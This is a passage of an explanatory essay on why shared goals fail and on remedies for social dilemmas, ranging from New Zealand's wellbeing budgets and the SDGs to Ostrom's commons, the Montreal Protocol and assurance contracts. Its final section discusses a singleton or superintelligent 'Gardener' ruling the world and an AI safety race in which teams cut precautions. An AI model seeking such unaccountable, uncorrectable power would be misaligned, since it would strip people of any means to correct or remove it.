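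A government that aimed only to maximize wellbeing would have asked whether borrowing another billion dollars would do more good than harm. It might still have decided not to borrow. Grimes defended the limit because builders and machinery were already fully employed, so more construction spending would mostly have raised prices. That is an argument about wellbeing, but officials had no opportunity to make it in the process.

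Iceland's government consulted the public, chose six wellbeing priorities, and then based its five-year fiscal strategy on them. Choosing priorities before planning the budget seems a more sensible order. Even in Iceland, according to Gaukroger, spending on the priorities remained a small share of the total.

### Fifty-nine too many

Grimes's best-known objection appeared a few days after the budget in interest.co.nz's *Wellbeing expert and former RBNZ Chair Arthur Grimes*. He said the framework's 60 indicators were "59 too many". The OECD counts 55 in the first version, but the difference hardly affects his point.

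The framework listed the indicators without settling how much each one mattered, a difficulty the finance minister, Grant Robertson, had acknowledged. If a road scheme would help drivers stuck in traffic but make the air worse for pedestrians, listing both travel times and air quality doesn't show whether to build it.

Grimes would have kept one indicator, people's rating of their own lives from 0 to 10, which is the basis of the WELLBY. The other 59 could help explain why the rating rose or fell. This would at least give officials a common unit for comparing drivers with pedestrians.

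It would not have solved Upton's problem. Many environmental policies mainly benefit people who can't yet answer a survey, and nobody knows what they will value. Upton worried that such policies would be at a disadvantage if every environmental benefit had to be expressed as wellbeing, because their effects are harder to measure than those of a new clinic. He suggested instead giving ministers a short list of long-term environmental problems every year, whether or not anyone had expressed them as wellbeing. That means giving up on a single measure where measurement is weakest, and relying on someone's judgement to weigh the environment against everything else.

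Grimes also wanted targets. He said governments like to announce how much they are spending, but should also state what they expect to achieve with it. Victoria University of Wellington's *Bipartisan approach will get best of wellbeing* (2019) lists ten sensible wellbeing targets, such as reducing violent crime by 20 percent and immunising 95 percent of infants. Only one of the ten, on child poverty, was in the Wellbeing Budget. The other nine came from the previous National government, and Labour had cancelled them.

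### A law that any goal could satisfy

In 2020 New Zealand's Parliament added wellbeing requirements to the Public Finance Act, which governs how governments spend and borrow. The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) describes these requirements. Before each budget, the finance minister had to state the government's wellbeing objectives and explain how they would support long-term wellbeing. On budget day, the government had to explain how the objectives had guided its decisions. The Treasury also had to report on the country's wellbeing every four years.

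The objectives had to relate to social, economic, environmental and cultural wellbeing, or to anything else the government considered good for long-term wellbeing. That last option made the requirement very easy to meet. National returned to power after the 2023 election and declared in 2024 that its existing goals were also its wellbeing objectives.

The New Zealand Government was still setting goals for its budget in its *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026* (2026). The three goals were to make the economy stronger and more productive, make public services more efficient, and get government finances back in order. The report explains in a few sentences how these goals guided the budget.

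You could defend this, since unemployment and bad hospitals do make people's lives worse, and a government may honestly believe that growth is the best way to help. But the law's supporters wanted governments to consider what economic goals leave out, and a government that can define its economic goals as wellbeing can comply without doing so.

In January 2025 the Treasury compared three options: keeping the law, removing the wellbeing requirements, or making them stricter. Under the strict version, the government would have had to state the outcomes it intended to achieve, so that people could later hold it to account. The Treasury scored the two changes against the existing law, counting the first criterion double:

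| | Remove the requirements | Make them stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Informing the public (counts double) | + | + |
| Consistency over time | – | + |
| Flexibility for governments | + | – |
| Likely to last | + | – |

Removal won because it left governments freer and because a future government would be more likely to repeal a strict law. The Treasury was probably right about the risk of repeal, but this put supporters of the law in a difficult position, because a weak requirement had let the government carry on as before.

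The Treasury also argued that the extra list of objectives was confusing and cited Gill's finding that wellbeing budgeting had made little difference. Its quality assurance panel judged that the Treasury's analysis only partly met the required standard, because the Treasury had consulted the public service and two parliamentary offices but not the public.

The first four-yearly wellbeing report was detailed and complied with the law, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Realising the objectives of Te Tai Waiora*. But the Auditor-General found it unclear how the report's explanation of wellbeing related to the Treasury's frameworks, so readers might struggle to connect the two.

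The New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) removed all of these requirements and deleted the words "and wellbeing" from a heading in the Act. It passed on 31 March 2026 and took effect on 1 July. In the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), finance minister Nicola Willis argued that a strong economy and better public services already advance wellbeing. She wanted the Treasury to focus on economic advice instead of "hazy feel-good ideas".

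Future governments can still set wellbeing objectives if they want to. They could have done so before 2020 as well.

### The Sustainable Development Goals

The largest trial of agreed goals began in 2015, when United Nations members adopted the 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). Their subjects include poverty, health, education, the oceans and peace. The goals are broken down into 169 more specific targets, most with a deadline of 2030. The agreement isn't legally binding, and countries report on their own progress voluntarily.

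United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), published in July, assesses the 139 targets that have enough data to show a trend:

| Progress since 2015 | Share of the 139 targets |
|---|---|
| On track or already met | 15% |
| Moderate | 21% |
| Marginal | 32% |
| None | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

The first two rows add up to the report's headline figure of 36 percent. The next two add up to 49 percent, the share of targets on which the world is moving too slowly or not at all.

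In June 2026, the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a research network that works with the UN, reported that the world will meet only 16 percent of the targets by the deadline (*Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026*, 2026). This figure includes only targets that are on track, so it should be compared with the UN's 15 percent, which it nearly matches, and not with the 36 percent.

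They reach their results by different methods. Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues (2026) calculated the 16 percent figure in *The SDG Index and Dashboards* using indicators they chose themselves, including rankings of press freedom and perceived corruption. Where a UN target has no clear number, they took one from research or from the best-performing countries. Their target for inequality is for the richest tenth of people to receive no more total income than the poorest 40 percent. The UN target is for the incomes of the poorest 40 percent to grow faster than the average. A country can therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

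### What did the goals cause?

Neither figure shows what difference the SDGs made. To find that out, we would have to know what would have happened without them, and there is no group of similar countries that never adopted them to compare with.

Suppose a country reduced child deaths by 3 percent a year both before and after 2015. It may be on track to meet the target, although its rate of progress didn't change when it adopted the goal. Now suppose hunger in another country rose by 10 percent during a war, but would have risen by 20 percent without the aid that the goals helped to attract. That country counts as a failure even though the goals helped to limit hunger there.

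The targets with the best results show the first difficulty. According to Fuller and colleagues, the five most on track are mobile broadband subscriptions, internet use, access to electricity, births to teenagers and new HIV infections. The share of people online rose from 40 to 74 percent in about a decade, but phone companies had good reason to sell internet access without UN encouragement. Efforts to fight HIV had also begun decades before 2015.

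The failures don't clearly count against the goals either. Aid from rich countries fell by 23 percent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and the number of violent conflicts reached its highest level in decades. Perhaps the goals could not have prevented this, but governments that took them seriously would have been less likely to cut aid, so we can't treat the cuts as bad luck.

Coordination failure between countries is at most part of the reason some goals are further off track than others. If it were the main obstacle, countries should do best on targets whose benefits they keep and worst on those whose benefits go mostly to others. Some evidence fits this pattern. Two of the four goals furthest off track concern life in the oceans and life on land, while most of the countries that improved quickly did so on social and economic targets. But the other two concern cities and the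 quality of government, where a country keeps most of the benefits of progress.

A better test is whether governments changed their laws, budgets or institutions because of the goals. Frank Biermann and colleagues (2022) looked for such changes in *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals*, a review of more than 3,000 studies. They found that the goals had mainly changed how governments and organisations talked about development. New laws and changes in spending were rare. The review covered only about the first five years, and some effects may take longer, but it is the best evidence available on the question. Its findings resemble Upton's in New Zealand.

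The goals' effect on data collection is fairly easy to trace. In 2015, nearly 40 percent of the indicators had no agreed method of measurement, and now they all do. The UN's database covered 115 indicators in 2016 and 233 in 2026. Many countries would probably not have collected these figures, or at least not in a comparable form, if nobody had asked for them. Aid cuts now threaten this achievement too, because many poorer countries rely on aid to pay for their statistics.

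### Agreeing on what to measure

The UN is also trying to agree on how to measure progress. In 2024 its members called for indicators to complement GDP, and the Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. The group presented its final report on 7 May 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

They proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, about half of them taken from the SDGs. The overall aim is "equitable, inclusive and sustainable well-being", and the indicators fall under four headings: basic principles such as peace and human rights, current wellbeing, equity, and sustainability. In October 2025, participants at an event with Lustig had stressed the need for a set of only 15 to 20. Such a list can easily grow, since leaving out an indicator annoys the people who care about it.

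The alternative to a dashboard is an index that combines all the measures into one number. An index is easier to report and compare, but someone has to decide how much each measure counts. If one country scores 80 for health and 40 for the environment, and another scores 60 and 65, which one ranks higher depends on that decision.

| | Health | Environment | Index, equal weights | Index, health counts double |
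|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 67 |
| Country B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 62 |

Country B does better if the two count equally, but country A does better if health counts for more than about 56 percent. Neither government will happily accept weights that make it look worse, but they can use a dashboard to agree on the facts without agreeing on the weights.

But a government choosing between a hospital and a wetland still has to decide how much weight to give each. If it never states those weights, its decisions may be as inconsistent as the ones about the two coal plants.

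Governments have not settled the matter. Spain, which was helping to lead the talks, collected more than 160 submissions over the summer. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index, according to the paper that followed in September. In November, Spain and Malaysia published a plan for further talks, which should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and the United Kingdom tracks 59 indicators of wellbeing.

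### Wales and Australia

Wales passed a stronger law, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to work towards seven goals in everything they do. A Future Generations Commissioner must assess how well the government's draft budgets fit the Act. New Zealand's law created no such post, so no official was responsible for objecting if a government relabelled its goals.

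Gaukroger writes that people regard Wales as a world leader in this field, but she finds that dividing the budget among departments still hinders joint work. Officials have a legal duty to cooperate, but this changes little while their money still comes through their own departments.

In the early 2000s, Australia's statistics bureau was the first in the world to publish a broad measure of national progress, and the Australian Treasury developed a wellbeing framework that later helped inspire New Zealand's. Both lasted more than a decade, under governments of both main parties, according to *Lessons from Past Frameworks* (2023) by the Australian think tank CPD. The bureau's measure ended in 2014 despite its international reputation.

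In 2023 the Australian Treasury started again with *Measuring What Matters*, a framework of 50 indicators. *Towards a wellbeing economy*, which compares the two countries, finds that both have had trouble choosing measures, working out how they affect one another, and getting reliable data. These difficulties would exist even if everybody agreed on the goal.

### Too many goals, no enforcement or no agreement?

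There are at least three possible reasons why these goals had such weak effects, and they call for different remedies.

One problem is that there were too many indicators. Suppose a spending proposal has a 5 percent chance of improving any particular indicator, and these chances are independent. With five indicators, the proposal has a 23 percent chance of improving at least one, and with 60 it has a 95 percent chance. A department can then justify nearly anything it already wanted to do. Upton worried that departments would present their environmental proposals as serving whichever part of wellbeing was in favour.

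Reducing the number of goals isn't enough. New Zealand's 2019 budget had only five priorities, yet Upton found little change in how officials judged proposals. The next government had only three goals, all of which it had already chosen.

Another possible reason is that nobody enforced the goals. England's ambulance services had the same response target for years, but many came close to it only once managers could lose their jobs for missing it. Even allowing for the figures that some services altered, enforcement clearly changed what people did. Neither the SDGs nor New Zealand's law had similar enforcement.

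A minister can threaten to dismiss an ambulance manager, but it is much harder to hold the minister to a goal she doesn't share. Parliament can repeal its own laws, and no authority can make a country pursue the Sustainable Development Goals. The United States accepted the goals in 2015 and, according to the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, now actively opposes them.

The third possible reason is that people had never really agreed. New Zealand's parties both said they wanted wellbeing, but Labour thought this required new objectives, while National thought growth and good public services would achieve it. Hayek thought the phrase "general welfare" concealed this kind of disagreement. Agreeing on the SDGs was even easier, because governments could sign up to all 17 goals without deciding which to give up when two conflicted.

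These cases can't show how much each reason contributed, because most of the goals were numerous, unenforced and vague all at once. But a lack of agreement seems the hardest to fix, since governments that don't agree on a goal have little reason to shorten the list of goals or accept penalties for missing them. When the New Zealand Treasury consulted the public in 2018, most respondents supported the wellbeing law, but many warned that it would need support from both sides of politics to last.

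## What can solve these failures without a shared goal?

The ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* describes a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows until they have ruined the pasture. Hardin didn't trust appeals to conscience, because he expected people who restrained themselves to lose out to people who didn't. He thought a commons could survive only through private ownership or state coercion. Both remedies change what a herder gains by overgrazing, so they don't require him to care about his neighbours.

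In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) accepted that many commons end as Hardin described, but denied that state control and private ownership were the only ways to prevent this. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons.

### What a distant regulator can get wrong

Ostrom began with two herders who share a meadow. In the first row of the table, nobody regulates them. In the second, a government agency imposes a 2-unit fine on anyone who overgrazes and never makes a mistake. In the third, the agency judges each herder correctly only 70 percent of the time, so it misses some culprits and fines some innocent people.

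| | Both hold back | Only one overgrazes | Both overgraze |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 10 each | 11 for the overgrazer, –1 for the other | 0 each |
| Perfect regulator | 10 each | 9 for the overgrazer, –1 for the other | –2 each |
| Regulator right 70% of the time | 9.4 each | 9.6 for the overgrazer, –1.6 for the other | –1.4 each |

A regulator that is always right solves the problem, because the fine is larger than what a herder gains by overgrazing. If the regulator is right only 70 percent of the time, a herder again does better by overgrazing, whatever the other does. Both overgraze and end up with –1.4, which is worse than having no regulator. With a fine of 2, the regulator has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to do any good.

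A fine of 3 would have worked even at 70 percent, although honest herders would have paid an average of 0.9 each for things they hadn't done. The example therefore shows that whether regulation works depends on information that a distant agency may not have. Ostrom thought advocates of state control usually took that information for granted.

Private ownership has practical problems too. If the herders split the meadow and rain falls on a different part each year, one may have no grass while the other has more than he needs. Fisheries are even harder to divide, because fish move across boundaries.

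Ostrom proposed instead that the two herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. Each can refuse to sign unless the terms leave him better off, so neither can do worse than his current payoff of 0. They also use the meadow every year, so they know roughly how much grazing it can take and can see each other's animals.

Governments have sometimes destroyed arrangements like this because they didn't notice them. Ostrom cites Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, where the state took over forests that villages had managed for generations. In some countries it then hired too few foresters and paid them so little that many took bribes. Forests that only villagers had been allowed to use became open to anyone.

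### How fishermen in Alanya shared the sea

Ostrom's first field case was Alanya, a town on the Turkish coast where about 100 people fished from small boats. In the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. Members of the local cooperative began to experiment, and after more than a decade they had settled on these rules:

1. Every September, the fishermen list everyone with a licence who wants to take part, whether or not they belong to the cooperative.
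2. They also list the named fishing sites, which are far enough apart that a net at one doesn't block the fish from the next.
3. They draw lots for their starting sites.
4. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, and then one site west every day until May, because the fish reverse their migration.
5. Everyone endorses the list, and the fishermen leave a copy with the mayor and the local police.

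According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file kept at Arizona State University, the fishery had 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983. Fishermen who drew no site mended their nets or fished with lines until their turn came.

The system needs almost no policing. A fisherman arrives early when it is his turn at a good site, so he catches anyone who has taken his place. The others back him up because they want the same protection when their turn comes. Ostrom reports that the few violations were easily settled at the coffeehouse.

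*Community-level natural resource management institutions* (Kaivanto, 2018) explains why the daily move matters. Suppose two boats share a good site worth 14 and a poor one worth 6. If both go to the good site, they get 7 each, and the fishery produces 14 instead of 20. A single lottery for the whole season wouldn't prevent this, because the loser could raise his catch from 6 to 7 by intruding on the winner. If they swap sites every day, each averages 10. Intruding on a day assigned to the poor site still gains 1, but if the rotation then breaks down, both go back to 7 a day. With many boats, someone who stays at the best site also takes a different neighbour's turn every day, and soon everyone in the harbour is against him.

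The fishermen in Alanya only had to prefer taking fair turns to fighting every day. They didn't have to want the greatest total catch or care how the others did. But the rules decided where people fished, not how much they caught, so they solved a narrower problem than Hardin's. The SES Library found no later study of the fishery, so it is unclear whether the system has lasted.

### Ostrom's principles and how they fared

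Ostrom compared cases that had lasted, some for centuries, with others that had failed. The successful ones had very different rules, but she found that they tended to share eight features. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás checked these features against 91 later studies, from which they drew 77 detailed cases. They split three of the features in two. The table shows how often communities succeeded with and without each feature, leaving out cases with no information on it.

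| Principle | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. What people get matches what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
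| 4. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. The monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and increase | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Larger systems consist of smaller ones in layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

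Japanese mountain villages used some of these features. Patrols on horseback guarded the common land, and a first offender might only have to give them some cash and sake, but serious offenders could be banished. In Valencia, farmers take disputes over irrigation water to a court that has met outside the cathedral on Thursdays for centuries. It uses no lawyers and decides on the spot.

The evidence supported every principle, most strongly the use of monitors who answer to the users. But the studies can't prove that the principles cause success. A community whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to hire honest monitors and to look after its forest. And in one study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble.

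Cox and colleagues also report critics who looked beyond the rules for an explanation. One, who studied Indonesian fisheries, thought that trust and legitimacy were what really held communities together, and that features such as clear boundaries explained only part of their success. If so, Ostrom's communities may depend on shared values after all, but values such as keeping your word and taking your turn require much less agreement than a common view of what society is for.

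Ostrom acknowledged that some groups can't escape these failures on their own. Powerful people who gain from the current arrangement may block any change, so the problem is partly a conflict over who gets what. *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Basurto and Ostrom, 2009) adds that Hardin is often right about places where users are completely anonymous.

This is a serious limit for global problems, because billions of people burn fossil fuels and can't watch one another or keep a polluter out of the atmosphere. Cox and colleagues thought that some principles, such as matching costs to benefits, might still apply at that scale, but hadn't tested this. Alanya's fishermen also had a mayor, a police force and a national law that recognised local arrangements, whereas countries have no comparable authority above them.

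### A treaty that changed the game

Countries have nevertheless solved at least one global problem. In 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The ozone layer protects everyone from ultraviolet light, so a country could hope to keep using cheap CFCs while others paid to replace them.

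The treaty banned members from trading these chemicals, or products that used them, with countries that hadn't joined, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Each new member shrank the market for those outside. The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that this changed countries' incentives.

Suppose a country trades the affected goods with 100 others, and its trade with each is worth 2. Phasing out the chemicals would cost it 100 more than it would gain from its own contribution to protecting the ozone layer. Without the trade ban, it keeps all its trade whether or not it joins, so it is always 100 better off staying out. With the ban, members and outsiders can't trade these goods with each other.

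| Other countries that have joined | Result if you join | Result if you stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –100 | 200 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 75 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

A purely selfish country will join once more than 75 others have. The ban turns a social dilemma into an assurance problem, with one equilibrium in which everybody joins and another in which nobody does. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, stress that this is the best such a link can achieve; countries still have to reach the equilibrium in which everybody joins.

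The treaty helped with that too. It would take effect only once at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's supply had ratified it. Members later set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, which compensated some of those who would otherwise have lost out.

Every country has now joined the treaty, and the world has stopped making nearly all the chemicals it covers. The 2025 ozone hole over Antarctica was small and short-lived, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. US agencies ranked it the fifth smallest since 1992, as The Earth & I's *An Eco-Success Story* reports. In 2024, the ozone deficit peaked at 46.1 million tonnes, below the 1990 to 2020 average, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. One or two good years prove little, and WMO (2025) attributed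 the mild result in 2024 partly to natural causes. The long-term trend is better evidence. A 2022 scientific assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue.

The trade ban deserves only part of the credit. American officials calculated in the 1980s that the United States would gain from phasing out CFCs even if it acted alone, mostly because fewer people would get skin cancer. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. For the countries that mattered most at the start, phasing out CFCs was a fairly mild social dilemma or none at all.

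### Why carbon is harder

Suppose phasing out the pollution costs a country 250 instead of 100. Even if all 100 others have joined, it gets –50 by joining and 0 by staying out. Joining is never worthwhile, so the good equilibrium disappears.

Members could respond by banning more kinds of trade. But fossil fuels help to make and move nearly everything, so a ban on trade in goods that involve carbon would cover nearly all trade. That would hurt the members badly too, so outsiders might not believe the threat.

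Barrett criticised the Kyoto Protocol for putting all sectors and greenhouse gases into one agreement. This was meant to let countries cut emissions wherever it was cheapest, but it also made the treaty only as enforceable as its weakest part. Separate agreements could each use whatever enforcement suits their industry. The members of the Montreal Protocol took a similar approach in 2016, when they extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators.

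Countries can also choose technologies that become more attractive as others adopt them. An electric car is more useful once neighbouring countries have chargers, and batteries get cheaper as factories make more of them. In slides from a talk, Barrett (2022) set out a treaty for such cases. Countries first decide whether to take part, and those that do then decide together whether to switch. They switch only if there are enough of them to pass the tipping point, after which the remaining countries follow out of self-interest. This way, no country has to bear the high cost of switching almost alone.

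This works only where a tipping point exists. Some ways of cutting emissions, such as capturing carbon dioxide from a cement plant, may stay expensive no matter how many countries adopt them. Political scientists also disagree about how much of the problem lies between countries rather than within them, and a treaty can't by itself overcome a coal company's opposition at home.

### How a pledge helped to end footbinding

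Families in China bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. They bent a young girl's toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly to stop it growing, which caused years of pain and often left her barely able to walk. The custom then disappeared within about a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and practically zero by 1919.

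The political scientist Gerry Mackie, who cites these figures in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), explained why the custom lasted so long and ended so suddenly. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they believed that no respectable family would otherwise accept them as wives. Even parents who hated the practice would have harmed their daughter's prospects by giving it up alone. They faced an assurance problem, and just telling them that footbinding was cruel would not have solved it.

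Reformers did tell them that, and also that women in the rest of the world managed without footbinding. They also founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie considered these associations decisive. The promise about sons made it safe for families to leave their daughters' feet unbound. If 50 families joined, each daughter had the sons of 49 other families to marry, whatever the rest of China did. Members also had a reason to recruit, since every new family gave their children more possible spouses.

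The families had always wanted their daughters to marry well, and the pledge gave them a way to achieve this without binding the girls' feet, so they didn't need a new goal.

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates dispute this account in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), which draws on interviews with elderly women in rural China. They argue that binding kept girls sitting at work such as spinning, and that it declined when factory cloth made that work unprofitable. Governments also banned binding. These explanations can all be partly true, but if girls' labour was the main reason for binding, easing parents' worries about marriage would not have changed many minds.

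Mackie expected similar pledges to end female genital cutting, and campaigners in Senegal and elsewhere have organised public declarations against it. But Charles Efferson and colleagues (2015) studied communities in Sudan and found that the share of families who cut their daughters varied smoothly from place to place. If families were mainly matching their neighbours, either nearly every family in a community or almost none should have done it. A pledge can do little to stop parents who would continue even if everybody else stopped.

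People also have to keep their pledges. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) uses a computer model of firms that could commit in advance to coordinate their choice of technology. For the same budget, rewarding firms that kept their commitments led to more coordination than fining those that broke them. One likely reason is that a firm can avoid the fine by never committing.

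### Paying people if the plan fails

Crowdfunding sites use assurance contracts, in which you pledge money but pay only if enough other people pledge too. This removes the risk of paying for a project that fails because too few people fund it. But if you expect the project to fall short, you have no reason to sign.

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed an improvement called the dominant assurance contract. Suppose ten neighbours would each gain $100 from a footbridge that costs $600. An entrepreneur offers them a contract. If all ten sign, each pays $70 and she builds the bridge. If anyone refuses, nobody pays, and she gives $5 to each person who signed.

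| | The other nine all sign | At least one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **You sign** | $30 | $5 |
| **You refuse** | $0 | $0 |

You do better by signing in both cases, so you don't need to guess what your neighbours will do. They are in the same position, so all ten sign. The entrepreneur never has to pay the $5 and makes a profit of $100.

The example works because the entrepreneur knows what the bridge is worth to each neighbour. If one neighbour would gain only $50 from it, he will refuse to pay $70. The other nine can then sign just to collect their $5, and the entrepreneur loses $45. She could protect herself by requiring only eight signatures at a slightly higher price, but that would bring back the free-riding that usually defeats voluntary contracts in large groups.

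Refund bonuses seem to help on a small scale. In laboratory experiments by Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas (2021), projects succeeded more often when people who pledged early were promised a bonus if the project failed. The method is promising for small projects such as a footbridge, but much less likely to pay for a country's defence.

### One authority over everything

Each of these remedies addresses one problem, and people have to invent and defend it while competition continues elsewhere. The most centralised alternative is a single authority that can prevent defection everywhere.

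The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom suggested that even a moral code might count, if everybody held it and it included effective means of enforcement.

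In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander proposed a superintelligence that shares human values as a guardian. He called it a Gardener because it would protect what people care about from competition, as a gardener protects flowers from weeds. He also considered human rulers, but a country that isolates itself to preserve its values still has to compete with countries that don't. A Gardener would have no rivals, so competition couldn't force it to sacrifice human values.

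Such an authority could solve every social dilemma in this account. It could fine each fish farmer who disconnects his filter, enforce a climate treaty and stop arms races. It could also restrain competitors such as the sect of rats that gave up art, and so stop selection, which is much harder to do by voluntary agreement. Assurance problems would be easier still, since the authority would only have to announce what everyone should do and be believed.

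But an enforcer that can prevent defection can also prevent defections that would do good. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two prisoners in the mafia, which kills informers. The threat solves their prisoner's dilemma by keeping both silent, though everyone else would have preferred a confession. A tobacco company that told the truth about smoking in 1960 would have been defecting from its industry's agreement. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, a perfect enforcer could keep the shocks going forever.

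A singleton therefore needs a goal, or at least a list of things to prevent. A short list, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues, would need much less agreement than a complete theory of the good life, and would leave people free to disagree about the rest. But it would leave most multipolar traps in place. To remove more of them, the singleton would have to know more about what people value, and the objections to aggregate wellbeing or any other single goal would apply again.

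### Error, abuse and permanence

Even with an acceptable goal, the authority could be wrong about how to achieve it. Ostrom's regulator made the herders poorer although it had the same goal as they did. When one country makes such a mistake, its citizens can see people in other countries doing better. A singleton would have no other countries to be compared with, so it could keep making the same mistake. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes about facts. But Alexander's remedy also depends on avoiding a machine that sacrifices everything else to some worthless aim, which he himself describes as a nightmare.

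How people build the machine also matters. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the first to finish decides what everybody gets. If the teams compete closely enough, they all take fewer precautions. So they need to solve their own social dilemma before they can build a safe Gardener to solve the others.

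Abuse is a danger because a world government, like Acemoglu's ruling family, could not credibly promise to respect its own laws, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that rival countries are one of the main reasons totalitarian regimes end. Some regimes lose wars, and others end because their leaders lose faith in the system when they see how much better people live abroad. A world government would remove both pressures. It would also put at risk any benefits of spreading power widely.

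Permanence makes the other two problems much worse. Suppose an authority with a good ruler has a 1 percent chance each year of getting a bad one. If nobody can ever remove a bad ruler, the chance that the authority has one is 63 percent after 100 years and over 99 percent after 500. If people have a 10 percent chance each year of replacing a bad ruler with a good one, the authority will have a bad ruler only about 9 percent of the time in the long run.

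Bostrom recognised that a bad singleton would be a disaster for all of civilisation. He also pointed out that a singleton need not be a tyranny, since a world government could have elections, courts and a constitution that limits its powers. These safeguards would make the government easier to correct, but they work by letting people inside it obstruct one another. Parties and departments could then compete for votes and budgets, as they do now. An authority that nobody could obstruct would avoid that competition, but nobody could remove it.
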